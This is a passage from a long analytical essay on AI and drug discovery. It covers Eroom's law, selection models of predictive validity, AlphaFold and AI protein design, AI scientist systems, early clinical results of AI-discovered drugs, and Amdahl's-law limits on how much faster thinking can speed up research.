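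The second cause is the "cautious regulator". After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring companies to prove that a drug works. Previously, they only had to show that it was safe. Later scandals led to more requirements, which regulators rarely drop. Scannell now thinks the name is unfair because regulators mostly reflect what the public wants, and few people today would accept the way doctors experimented on patients in 1950.

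The third is a tendency to "throw money at it". Drug research earned unusually high profits until about 2000, so companies responded to problems by hiring more people and starting more projects.

The last cause, the "basic research–brute force bias", matters most for AI. The industry overestimated how much molecular knowledge and mass screening would raise the odds that a compound helps people. The other three causes could have made drugs more expensive even if the new tools had worked as their makers hoped. Scannell acknowledges that researchers have proposed many causes without establishing which matter most.

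One reason is that laboratory work makes up a small share of the cost of developing a drug, so making it cheaper saves little. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* cites a 2024 report for the US health department, which found that laboratory and animal work accounts for 7% of what companies spend directly on developing a drug, and the three phases of trials for about 68%.

Those figures, however, leave out failed projects, which take most of the money. When nine in ten candidates fail in trials, each success has to pay for nine failures. Better tools could therefore have saved a lot of money by sending better candidates into trials. Chemists were making and testing far more compounds, and it seems natural that the best of 10,000 should be much better than the best of 1,000.

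### Choosing the best of many

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to explain why it often isn't. A simplified version fits in a few lines. Suppose a company tests N compounds in a laboratory model of a disease, such as cells in a dish or mice, and develops the one with the highest score. Call the score Y and the benefit in patients, which nobody knows yet, R. Measure both in standard deviations above or below the average candidate. The predictive validity of the laboratory model is the correlation between the two, written ρ. It is 1 if the laboratory ranks compounds exactly as patients would and 0 if the ranking is worthless. Then

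R = ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

Here Z stands for everything about the benefit that the laboratory model misses. It averages zero, and picking a compound with a high Y does nothing to raise it. So

expected benefit of the chosen compound = ρ × expected highest score among N compounds

If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected highest score can be looked up or computed:

| Predictive validity | Compounds tested | Expected highest score | Expected benefit |
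|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 |
| 0.2 | 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

Testing ten times as many compounds helps about as much as raising the correlation between laboratory scores and results in patients from 0.5 to 0.6. Very high scores are so rare on a bell curve that each tenfold increase in the number of compounds raises the top score only a little. With a poor laboratory model, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.3 helps as much as testing a thousand times as many compounds. People in drug research are much less likely to notice a difference of 0.1 in a correlation than a robot that works ten times as fast.

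The full model uses a different measure of success, the share of selected candidates that work, and allows for several tests in a row. In one example, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, a company has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, it has to screen 70, and a larger share of those it selects are bad. An extra test can make the selection worse if its results correlate closely with those of an earlier test but only barely with what happens in patients.

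These results assume that the scores and benefits follow bell curves, and that the correlation holds among the very best scores as well as the middling ones. The simplified version also treats the compounds as unrelated, although chemists often make thousands of variants of one molecule, and testing those is less useful than testing thousands of unrelated compounds. It also assumes that faster testing does not itself lower the correlation, as it might if a company replaced tests in mice with tests on a single protein. Scannell and Bosley tried other curves and often, but not always, got similar results.

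Even on these assumptions, testing more compounds never lowers the chance of success. Suppose a compound needs a benefit 3 standard deviations above the average to win approval. If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with benefit, the top scorer among 1,000 compounds has about a 6% chance of reaching that threshold, and the top scorer among 10,000 has about an 11% chance. Tenfold faster screening should then have nearly doubled the success rate, but candidates that entered trials were more likely to fail in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

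Something must have cancelled the gain, and in the model either of two changes could have done so. The first is the decline of laboratory models. If the correlation had once been 0.6, the best of 1,000 compounds would have had about a 10% chance of clearing the bar, almost the same as the best of 10,000 at 0.5. The second is the Beatles problem, which raises the bar. With the bar at 3.5 standard deviations, the best of 10,000 has a chance of less than 4%, which is lower than the company's chance at the start. Both changes would produce the same disappointing record, and the mathematics doesn't show how much each contributed.

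### Did laboratory models get worse?

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average predictive validity of laboratory models fell, because researchers stopped needing the best ones. Animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure responded to drugs much as people do. Researchers used them to find excellent drugs, the patents expired, and few new drugs were needed for those conditions. The remaining models, for advanced cancers and Alzheimer's, predict human responses less well, but scientists still use them because they have nothing better.

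The industry also moved its early tests further from patients. Psychiatrists in the 1950s tried new compounds directly on people, and as Scannell says, "people are a pretty good model of people". In the early 1970s James Black's team developed drugs against stomach acid partly by testing them in live animals. Each round of testing was slow and covered few compounds, but it showed potency, side effects and how the body handled the drug together. Companies that began screening against isolated proteins in the 1980s and 1990s could test far more compounds, but at first they often optimised only for tight binding and discovered other faults too late to fix them.

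This account fits the history well, but it is still a hypothesis. To measure predictive validity directly, researchers would have to give patients a large sample of compounds, including those that did badly in the laboratory, which would be unethical. Scannell and Bosley criticise the idea that earlier scientists picked the "low-hanging fruit". They say its supporters tend to infer from researchers' low output that the remaining drugs are harder to find. Their own hypothesis is open to a milder form of this criticism, since people mostly conclude that a laboratory model is poor after its drugs have failed.

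Ringel and colleagues reported in 2020 that the long decline in drug approvals per dollar had stopped around 2010 and that approvals per dollar had since risen modestly. Scannell, a co-author, attributes much of this to genetics. Where a rare disease or a type of cancer has a simple genetic cause, scientists can build a laboratory model with the same fault and select patients who share it. Cheap sequencing seems to have helped where it made laboratory tests more like the patients.

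*The endless frontier?* (2020), by Pammolli and colleagues, also reports a rise in productivity, based on more than 50,000 drug projects between 1990 and 2017. *Analysis of pharma R&D productivity* (2023), by Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, covers 16 of the largest companies, which spent $1.54 trillion between 2001 and 2020 and launched 251 new drugs. Its figures work out to about $7.0 billion per drug in the first decade and $5.7 billion in the second, before adjusting for inflation. But those companies licensed or bought 113 of the drugs, so other firms paid for part of the research.

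The recovery has not led to rapid growth in new drugs. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since 2010. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half of them for rare diseases, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. It approved 50 in 2024, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*.

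Companies had 5,995 drugs in development in 2001 and 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026). The count fell to 22,940 at the start of 2026, partly because the firm that compiles it changed its methods. Approvals have only about doubled since 2010. Returns on drug research have also been lower than the cost of capital. Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News reports an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that this research returned 1.2% a year on investment in 2022 and 5.9% in 2024, while the capital for it cost more than 11%.

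### More research, less progress per researcher

Medicine also looks unproductive when economists count researchers instead of dollars. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists defined research productivity as a field's output divided by the number of researchers its spending could hire. For new drugs, this measure fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2014, and it was even lower around 2007.

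"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also measures research productivity by the years of life saved through better survival, which is closer to what patients want. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with a gain of more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. For breast cancer, the gain fell from about 16 years to less than one. Both figures had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so the decline is not inevitable. Earlier diagnosis can also inflate this measure, as it does other survival statistics. The number of trials is also an imperfect measure of research effort, because so many trials only retest approved drugs.

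Falling productivity means that medicine needed ever more researchers to keep progressing at the same pace. This could encourage someone who expects millions of AI scientists, because they would do the additional work. But if productivity keeps falling as effort grows, ten times the researchers will bring much less than ten times the progress.

In *Could AI slow science?*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extra output can itself hold progress back. They point out that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of progress stayed flat or fell, which they call the production–progress paradox. They compare AI companies to a highway department that adds lanes when the delay is at a toll booth.

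Their main explanation is that scientists can read only a limited number of papers. When a field publishes more, its members rely on the famous papers and are less likely to notice unfamiliar ideas. Universities make this worse by rewarding long lists of publications, which gives young biologists a reason to study molecules already widely considered important. This would help explain why researchers keep returning to the same genes and drug targets.

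Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to add two problems. The first is error. Mistakes in using machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found no clinically useful tool. The second is prediction without understanding. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept their forecasts accurate by adding small extra circles to the planets' paths, and a powerful AI model could similarly keep predictions accurate under a wrong theory of a disease.

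The evidence that science as a whole has slowed is fairly weak. One well-known measure uses citations to judge how "disruptive" a paper is, and by that measure AlphaFold was not disruptive. The argument about attention also depends on the readers being human. An AI scientist could read every paper in a field, including the unpopular ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think AI could help find errors.

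Faster reading would do less to relieve the shortage of places in trials. Ben Liu, who runs a company that uses AI to help conduct trials, recalls offering a promising drug to a large firm and hearing that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. Liu has a commercial interest in this story, but it suggests that the bottleneck is the cost of developing drugs after they are found.

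### Is Eroom's law a fair test?

Critics of AI forecasts should be careful with Eroom's law, because it counts drug approvals rather than benefits to patients. A COVID-19 vaccine that protected billions of people counts as one approval, and so does a drug that slightly helps a few hundred people. The checkpoint drug pembrolizumab counted once, in 2014, though the FDA has since approved it for dozens of further uses. Counting this way makes the industry look less productive than it was. It may also overstate the recovery since 2010, because the average new drug is now suitable for fewer patients. Health gained per dollar would be a better measure, but Scannell thinks nobody can calculate it precisely.

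The long comparison is also unfair to the modern industry. A drug approved in 1950 had not passed the tests that the FDA now requires, so later approvals carry more information, which is expensive to obtain. George Yancopoulos, a co-founder of the drug maker Regeneron, says a trial cost about $10,000 per patient when the company began in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000. Without faster sequencing and screening, the cost per drug might have risen even more than a hundredfold. Eroom's law therefore shows only that other factors raised costs by more than the tools may have reduced them.

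The high bar set by old drugs is partly good news. Companies struggle to sell a new blood pressure pill because doctors already have cheap ones that work. New drugs for pancreatic cancer or schizophrenia face weak competition from existing drugs, so poor laboratory models are a more likely obstacle in those diseases.

Some tools did raise the odds that a drug would succeed. Genetic evidence more than doubles them, and The Century of Biology cites estimates that biologics succeed about twice as often as small molecules. Its author, who invests in young biotechnology companies, asks whether AI could have as large an effect. Two such improvements would together produce a fourfold gain if they did not overlap.

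A better reply from defenders of the forecast is that each earlier tool automated a single step, while people still chose the target, decided whether to trust results from mice, and designed the trial. An AI scientist would do all of this. Some of the waste came more from bad decisions than from a lack of instruments. Scannell has found that specialists usually know a lot about the faults of their laboratory models but seldom admit that one is useless, because their own projects might lose funding. An AI scientist with no project to protect could recommend running a tenth as many tests in a better model.

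Companies may not ask for that advice. Scannell says some of the first AI drug companies chose laboratory models because they were easy to automate, and he warns that bad data merely increase "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He expects a slower change, like the electrification of American factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts, so output hardly improved. The large gains came when they rebuilt the factories around small motors at each workstation, which took another 20 or 30 years. Amodei allows 5 to 10 years in his forecast, and in medicine both the laboratories and the hospitals that run trials would have to be rebuilt.

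## What have AI systems achieved in biomedical research so far?

AI has achieved the most in the early stages of biomedical research, before treatments are tested in patients. By December 2026, it could predict the shapes of most proteins, design new proteins that bind to a chosen target, and suggest drugs that worked on cells in a dish. AI had also found the target and designed the molecule for one drug that had entered phase III trials, but no such drug had reached the market.

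### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which determines what can bind to it. Scientists can read the chain's sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring a shape often takes months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence. It first gathers similar sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines this evidence with patterns learned from known structures, then predicts the position of every atom and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

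Few problems in biology suit machine learning as well as predicting the structures of proteins. Since 1971, researchers had been depositing measured structures in one public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 when Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. Replacing them would cost $17 billion, based on a common estimate of $100,000 per structure on average. Accuracy was also easy to define, because anyone can measure how far a predicted atom lies from its true position. And every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP had given teams the sequences of proteins whose structures were known but not yet public, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to an experiment. By contrast, researchers who predict whether a drug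 will help people with depression can only test that prediction blind by running a clinical trial.

AlphaFold has changed how biologists work. Google's *Gemini for Science* reports that AlphaFold has helped over 3 million researchers, though this figure measures use, not discoveries. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies research policy, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, although productive laboratories may have been quicker to adopt it. Google DeepMind has published about 200 million predicted protein structures. An atlas from Biohub, a non-profit founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, contains 1.1 billion, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026).

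An effect on approved drugs is much harder to find, partly because few projects that began with an AlphaFold prediction have had time to finish. There are also reasons to expect the effect to be modest. 凤凰网's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese overview of AI in medicine, notes that AlphaFold usually predicts a single shape, while real proteins move and change when something binds to them. The pocket that made the first direct RAS drug possible opened only when a compound bound there, so a prediction from the sequence alone could easily have missed it. Even a perfect structure does not show whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

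Newer models also predict how drugs bind. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, announced a model that doubled AlphaFold 3's performance on important tests. Abhi Mahajan, who builds AI models of tumours, praised the work in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*. But he said that people had promised for ten years that better design would bring better results in patients, and he saw no strong evidence that it had.

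### Designing proteins that bind

AlphaFold and its successors have been especially useful for designing new proteins. A designer first chooses a spot on the target protein. One model then draws a protein backbone that fits against that spot, another finds a sequence that should fold into the backbone, and a structure predictor checks whether the two proteins would bind. Researchers then test only the best candidates in the laboratory. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that early projects had to test 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find any that bound, while recent ones need to test tens or hundreds.

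Each project still needs an expert to choose among the models and run them for days or weeks. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) describes an attempt to have two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, do this work. Staff chose 16 targets, set a computing budget and wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words on how to run such a project, revising it over several test runs. The prompt did not specify where on a target to bind or what the new protein should look like. Claude read about each target, picked the binding sites, installed and ran publicly available design models, and ranked 30 designs per target. Each run took one or two days. Two outside laboratories then made the proteins and measured binding without knowing which model had designed them.

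One target clumped together and gave no usable data. Of the 1,320 designs against the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, and 14 of those targets had at least one design that bound. The designs Claude ranked first bound more often, at 49%. On RBX1, a protein targeted in a recent open competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. Shanehsazzadeh reports that Claude's best RBX1 design bound about 12 times as tightly as the winning entry when the same laboratory measured both.

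Anthropic compares Claude's success rate with the 10–15% typical in the field, but nobody gave human experts the same prompt, design models and computing budget. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better design models or more computing. Most of the targets were also standard ones that many groups had studied. None of Claude's 90 designs bound to a bacterial protein with a smooth surface. Adaptyv, one of the two testing laboratories, notes that Claude also did not beat the best competition entry against the Nipah virus. Adaptyv concludes that Claude is at least as good as an expert at operating the available design models, which seems fair. A later model, Mythos 5.1, raised the success rate to nearly 50% across 12 targets, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

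A protein that binds to its target still needs much more work before it could become a drug. Nobody tested whether Claude's proteins changed what a cell does, and small proteins of this kind are not a standard type of medicine. Researchers would next have to show that a design has the intended effect in cells and that a factory can make it reliably, before the usual tests in animals and people. Of the 233 binders tested on the mouse version of their target, 130 also bound to it, which will help with the animal tests.

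### Two AI scientists in *Nature*

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI scientists, Co-Scientist from Google DeepMind and Robin from the non-profit FutureHouse. Both consist of several AI agents with different tasks, and people carried out the experiments in both cases.

A user gives Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist a research goal in plain language. One AI agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, another criticises them, and a third compares them in pairs through simulated debates and ranks them by the results, as chess players are ranked. Other agents combine and improve the best ideas, and the user receives a research proposal. The paper *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that most of the computing goes into checking hypotheses.

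In one test, Co-Scientist looked for approved drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. A panel of 30 experts assessed its suggestions and chose the most promising. Three of the five drugs tested in the laboratory worked against leukaemia cells, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI*. However, many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish, and the experts had already filtered the list. A comparison with five drugs that haematologists had picked without the system's help would be more informative.

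A second test concerned liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Co-Scientist suggested targeting three kinds of protein that control which genes are active, and Gary Peltz's team at Stanford tested drugs against them on miniature livers grown from human stem cells. Drugs against two of the three reduced the scarring. But researchers had already studied the proposed drugs for this purpose, according to Kowatek's repost of a New Scientist article, *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*

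The most famous test used a result that nobody outside one laboratory knew. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before publishing the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five ranked explanations within two days, according to Google DeepMind. The top one matched his team's finding that certain pieces of DNA travel between species of bacteria by using the tails of different viruses. Co-Scientist had access to the team's 2023 paper on how these pieces take viral tails, so it already had much of the relevant information. Penadés's team had the same information but took years to reach the answer.

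Robin went further than Co-Scientist because it also analysed the results and chose the next experiment. FutureHouse used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed the literature and proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, then suggested drugs that might do this. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that people tested ten of them and Robin identified one that worked. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity, and the results pointed to a pump that removes fats from the cells. The best drug in a second round was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma. Robin also proposed an experimental compound, KL001, that acts on the cells' daily clock.

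Rodriques and colleagues describe the intellectual work in the Robin project as entirely AI-driven, but AACR reports that experts judged which hypotheses were feasible and wrote precise instructions for the agent that analysed the data. Robin also could not write laboratory protocols detailed enough to follow. FutureHouse estimates that Robin cut the work before an experiment from over 300 hours to under two.

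FutureHouse believes nobody had previously proposed ripasudil's class of drugs for the dry form of the disease. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that critics called the idea obvious in retrospect and that the team acknowledged it was not a bold leap. The evidence comes from cell experiments, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the treatments from both systems still need preclinical and clinical tests.

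These findings are modest, but Co-Scientist and Robin are good at finding the kind of connection between existing drugs and diseases that developers have often neglected. They are worse at judging which connections matter. In November 2025 FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific released Kosmos, a successor to Robin that reads about 1,500 papers per run. Outside experts judged 79% of the statements in its reports accurate, but only 58% of the statements that interpreted results. Ai2 reports in *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) that its system AutoDiscovery, in work with cancer researchers, produced hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little biological sense until experts supplied context.

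### Laboratories directed by AI

A few teams have let an AI model choose experiments over many rounds. OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio, for example, asked GPT-5 to improve a standard method for copying pieces of DNA in bacteria. GPT-5 proposed changes, and people tested them and gave the model the results. The best version was 79 times as efficient as the original and used a mechanism new to the method.

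In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. The robots tested about 36,000 mixtures of ingredients over six rounds, and the cost of making a test protein fell by about 40% compared with the best earlier method. People still prepared materials and looked after the machines.

Both projects improved a laboratory method rather than studying a disease. A machine could measure success within hours or days, which gave GPT-5 some of AlphaFold's advantages. Mahajan expects AI to progress more slowly in biology than in mathematics and programming because information about the most valuable medical questions arrives slowly. For example, a drug's harm to the heart may take months or years to appear.

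### Novices at the bench

Most laboratories do not have such robots, so people would have to carry out an AI's instructions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much chatbots help people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, to use the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks the volunteers worked without a teacher on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three.

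This is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial makes a very large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a useful one.

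The chatbots often gave the volunteers wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, but stronger reasoning will not necessarily help them teach manual skills. Both groups of volunteers found YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

The trial ended in August 2025, so it included none of the far stronger models released in 2026. One of its organisers, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), calls it a snapshot and wants similar trials every six months. Results already look different for biology tasks done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI did better on such tasks than novices with only the internet, and even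 better than experts. The trial also provides little evidence about professionals, because a trained technician can spot a bad instruction and already knows how to keep cells alive.

### From mice to patients

Some AI-designed compounds have worked in animals. In 2025 James Collins's group at MIT used AI to design millions of possible antibiotics and made 24 of them. Seven killed bacteria selectively, and two reduced infections in mice, one of gonorrhoea and the other of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many drugs. Infected mice are among the better laboratory models, so this result is encouraging.

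In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published the best-known estimate of how AI-discovered drugs fare in people. They found that 21 of the 24 drugs that had completed phase I had succeeded, as had 4 of the 10 that had completed phase II. The phase I rate of 88% was well above the industry's usual 40–65%, while the phase II rate of 40% was about average. With only ten drugs, though, the true phase II rate could plausibly be between 12% and 74%. If both rates held and the phase III success rate matched the industry's usual rate, 9–18% of AI-discovered drugs entering trials would reach the market, compared with 5–10% for drugs in general.

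That pattern makes sense if AI is better at designing molecules than at choosing targets, because phase I success depends heavily on the molecule, while drugs with the wrong target tend to fail in phase II. 凤凰网 cites a review which attributes about 30% of trial failures to toxicity and 40–50% to drugs that do not work well enough. Even if AI-designed molecules were never toxic, the failure rate would fall from about 90% to 63% at best.

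A 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" and finds that AI-derived drugs have the same difficulty in phase II as other drugs, according to Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*. Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of the resulting medicines have passed phase II. BenevolentAI's eczema drug failed at that stage in 2023. In 2025 Recursion dropped a drug for a rare disease of the brain's blood vessels because early signs of benefit did not last.

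Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been tested in a phase II trial. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills patients within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK known mainly from cancer research, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. In the trial, 71 patients received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. But each group had only about 18 patients, 16 of the 71 dropped out, and the uncertainty ranges for the two averages overlap.

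Phase III began in July 2026, about seven years after the project started. Insilico took roughly two and a half years to reach the first human trial, compared with the four-year average that Narasimhan gives. Early trials and preparations for phase III took the next four and a half years, so AI sped up the project mainly before any patient took the drug.

### What counts as an AI-discovered drug?

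Rentosertib is the leading case only if AI has to supply both the target and the molecule. Under looser definitions, AI already has successes in phase III and even an approval:

| Treatment | Contribution of AI or related software | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib for COVID-19 | Suggested a new use for an arthritis drug | FDA approval in 2022 |
| Zasocitinib for psoriasis | Helped chemists design a molecule for a known target | Met its phase III goals in 2025 |
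| Intismeran for melanoma | Chooses the contents of each patient's vaccine | Met its phase III goals in 2026 |
| Rentosertib for lung fibrosis | Picked the target and designed the molecule | Phase III began in 2026 |

In early 2020, BenevolentAI identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19 by searching a large database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases. In a British trial of about 8,000 people in hospital with COVID-19, 12% of those who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. Approval came only 27 months after BenevolentAI suggested the drug, because doctors already knew its side effects and there were plenty of patients during the pandemic.

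Zasocitinib is harder to classify as an AI achievement because the software behind it mainly calculates the physics of how a molecule binds, with machine learning in a supporting role, and another drug against the same target was already on the market. The loosest count of AI achievements would include the more than 500 submissions the FDA has received since 2016 that used AI at any stage, perhaps only to choose a dose or analyse data.

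In these four cases, the treatment that relied most on AI, rentosertib, has made the least progress towards approval. One reason is that the methods used to develop it are newer. Another is that baricitinib and zasocitinib built on what others had already learned about a drug's safety or a target's importance.

The melanoma vaccine, intismeran autogene, has caused the most argument. Moderna and Merck make a different vaccine for each patient. They sequence the tumour and healthy tissue to find the tumour's mutations, and an algorithm ranks the altered protein fragments by how likely they are to provoke an immune response. A strand of mRNA encodes up to 34 of these fragments. The patient's cells use it to make the fragments, which train T cells to attack the tumour. Patients also receive the checkpoint drug pembrolizumab.

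In an earlier trial with 157 patients, adding the vaccine to pembrolizumab roughly halved the risk of recurrence or death over five years. The phase III trial enrolled 1,137 people at high risk of relapse after surgery to remove melanoma. In August 2026 the companies announced that the vaccine had delayed both recurrence and spread to distant organs. They did not say by how much, and they were still following patients to see whether it lengthens survival.

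Primack and Rychlewski call this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but they see it more as a way to make decisions for individual patients than as drug development. The trial had no group that received vaccines designed by a simpler method, so nobody can calculate how much of the benefit came from the algorithm. Its share might be large. If a tumour has 340 candidate fragments and only ten would provoke a useful response, a random choice of 34 would include one of the ten on average, while a good ranking might include most of them. But an older, simpler program might do nearly as well, because immunologists have used neural networks since the 1990s to predict which fragments cells will display. To measure the algorithm's share, the companies would have to randomly assign patients to vaccines designed with different methods.

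The vaccine would hardly be practical without some kind of software, because someone would have to sort through each patient's mutations by hand within weeks. It is a real success for computing in medicine, but much weaker evidence about AI scientists, since people came up with the approach, chose the disease and designed the trials. Moderna and Merck began working together on such vaccines in 2016, ten years before the phase III result.

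## How much can faster thinking speed up research when experiments stay slow?

AI mainly shortened the early part of rentosertib's development, and computer engineers have a formula for such cases. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computer program helps only in proportion to the time the program spends on that part. If the part takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

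speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Suppose a 12-year drug programme consists of 3 years of thinking and 9 years of experiments, trials and review. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the programme becomes 1.29 times as fast. If the thinking becomes instant, the programme still takes 9 years, so it is only 1.33 times as fast. Faster thinking could bring a tenfold speed-up only if thinking took up at least 10.8 of the 12 years.

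The three-year figure is only an illustration, since drug developers don't record how long they spend thinking. They also do some of their thinking while cells grow or patients wait for their next scan, and speeding that up saves no time. But a good idea can make an experiment unnecessary, whereas Amdahl's law treats the rest of the work as fixed. If AI scientists could also cut the nine years of experiments by a third, the programme would take six years instead of twelve.

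### More drugs or earlier drugs

Amdahl's law limits how much faster a single project can finish, but the number of successes per year can increase by a larger factor. Suppose 100 drug candidates enter human trials each year and 10 reach the market. If AI scientists picked better candidates and 30 succeeded, three times as many drugs would reach the market, though none would get there sooner.

In *AI After Drug Development*, Mahajan says that drug developers rarely lack interesting ideas, but that testing each one is enormously expensive. His company, Noetik, uses AI to predict which patients will respond to a cancer drug. He puts the failure rate of cancer drugs at 95% and would be happy to lower it to 70%. That would raise the number of successes per 100 candidates from 5 to 30 without shortening any trial. Companies would also spend less on failures, so they could afford to test more drugs.

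Higher throughput can still mean an earlier treatment for patients with a particular disease. If companies test one candidate at a time and each test takes eight years, the average wait for the first success is 80 years when one in ten candidates works and about 27 years when three in ten work. If companies test ten candidates at once, the same improvement in success rate raises the chance that at least one works from 65% to 97%.

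Running projects in parallel helps less when each project builds on the results of the one before, so Amodei's forecast depends on how much of a century's work researchers could do at the same time.

### A production function for research

Economists use production functions to calculate how much output a mix of inputs yields. Let T be the amount of cognitive labour and E the amount of experiments, both set to 1 today. With equal weights on the two, the constant-elasticity production function is

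output = (½ × Tʳ + ½ × Eʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will raise its ratio of thinking to experiments by σ%. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/T + 1/E). Ten times the thinking then gives 2 ÷ 1.1, or 1.82 times the output. At an elasticity of 2, r is ½ and the output is the square of the average of √T and √E. The table shows the output when experiments stay at 1:

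| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is below 1, a fixed number of experiments puts a ceiling on output, however much thinking is added. If it is above 1, a laboratory could produce results without experiments. At an elasticity of 2, a hundred times the thinking and no experiments would still give 25 times today's output. That is believable in mathematics, but in medicine it would mean developing drugs without ever testing them, so an elasticity of 2 seems far too high there today.

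The ceiling of 2 also applies only if the number of experiments stays the same. If a laboratory spends half its budget on thinking and thinking becomes free, it can spend the savings on twice as many experiments, which raises the ceiling to 4. But more money can fund more trials only if enough patients are available, and it cannot shorten a five-year follow-up.

### Why the elasticity is hard to measure

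Nobody has given a field a hundred times as much thinking while holding its experiments fixed. Laboratories usually hire people and buy equipment together, so their records show little about the effect of either alone. Even a good estimate based on small changes may not hold for a hundredfold change.

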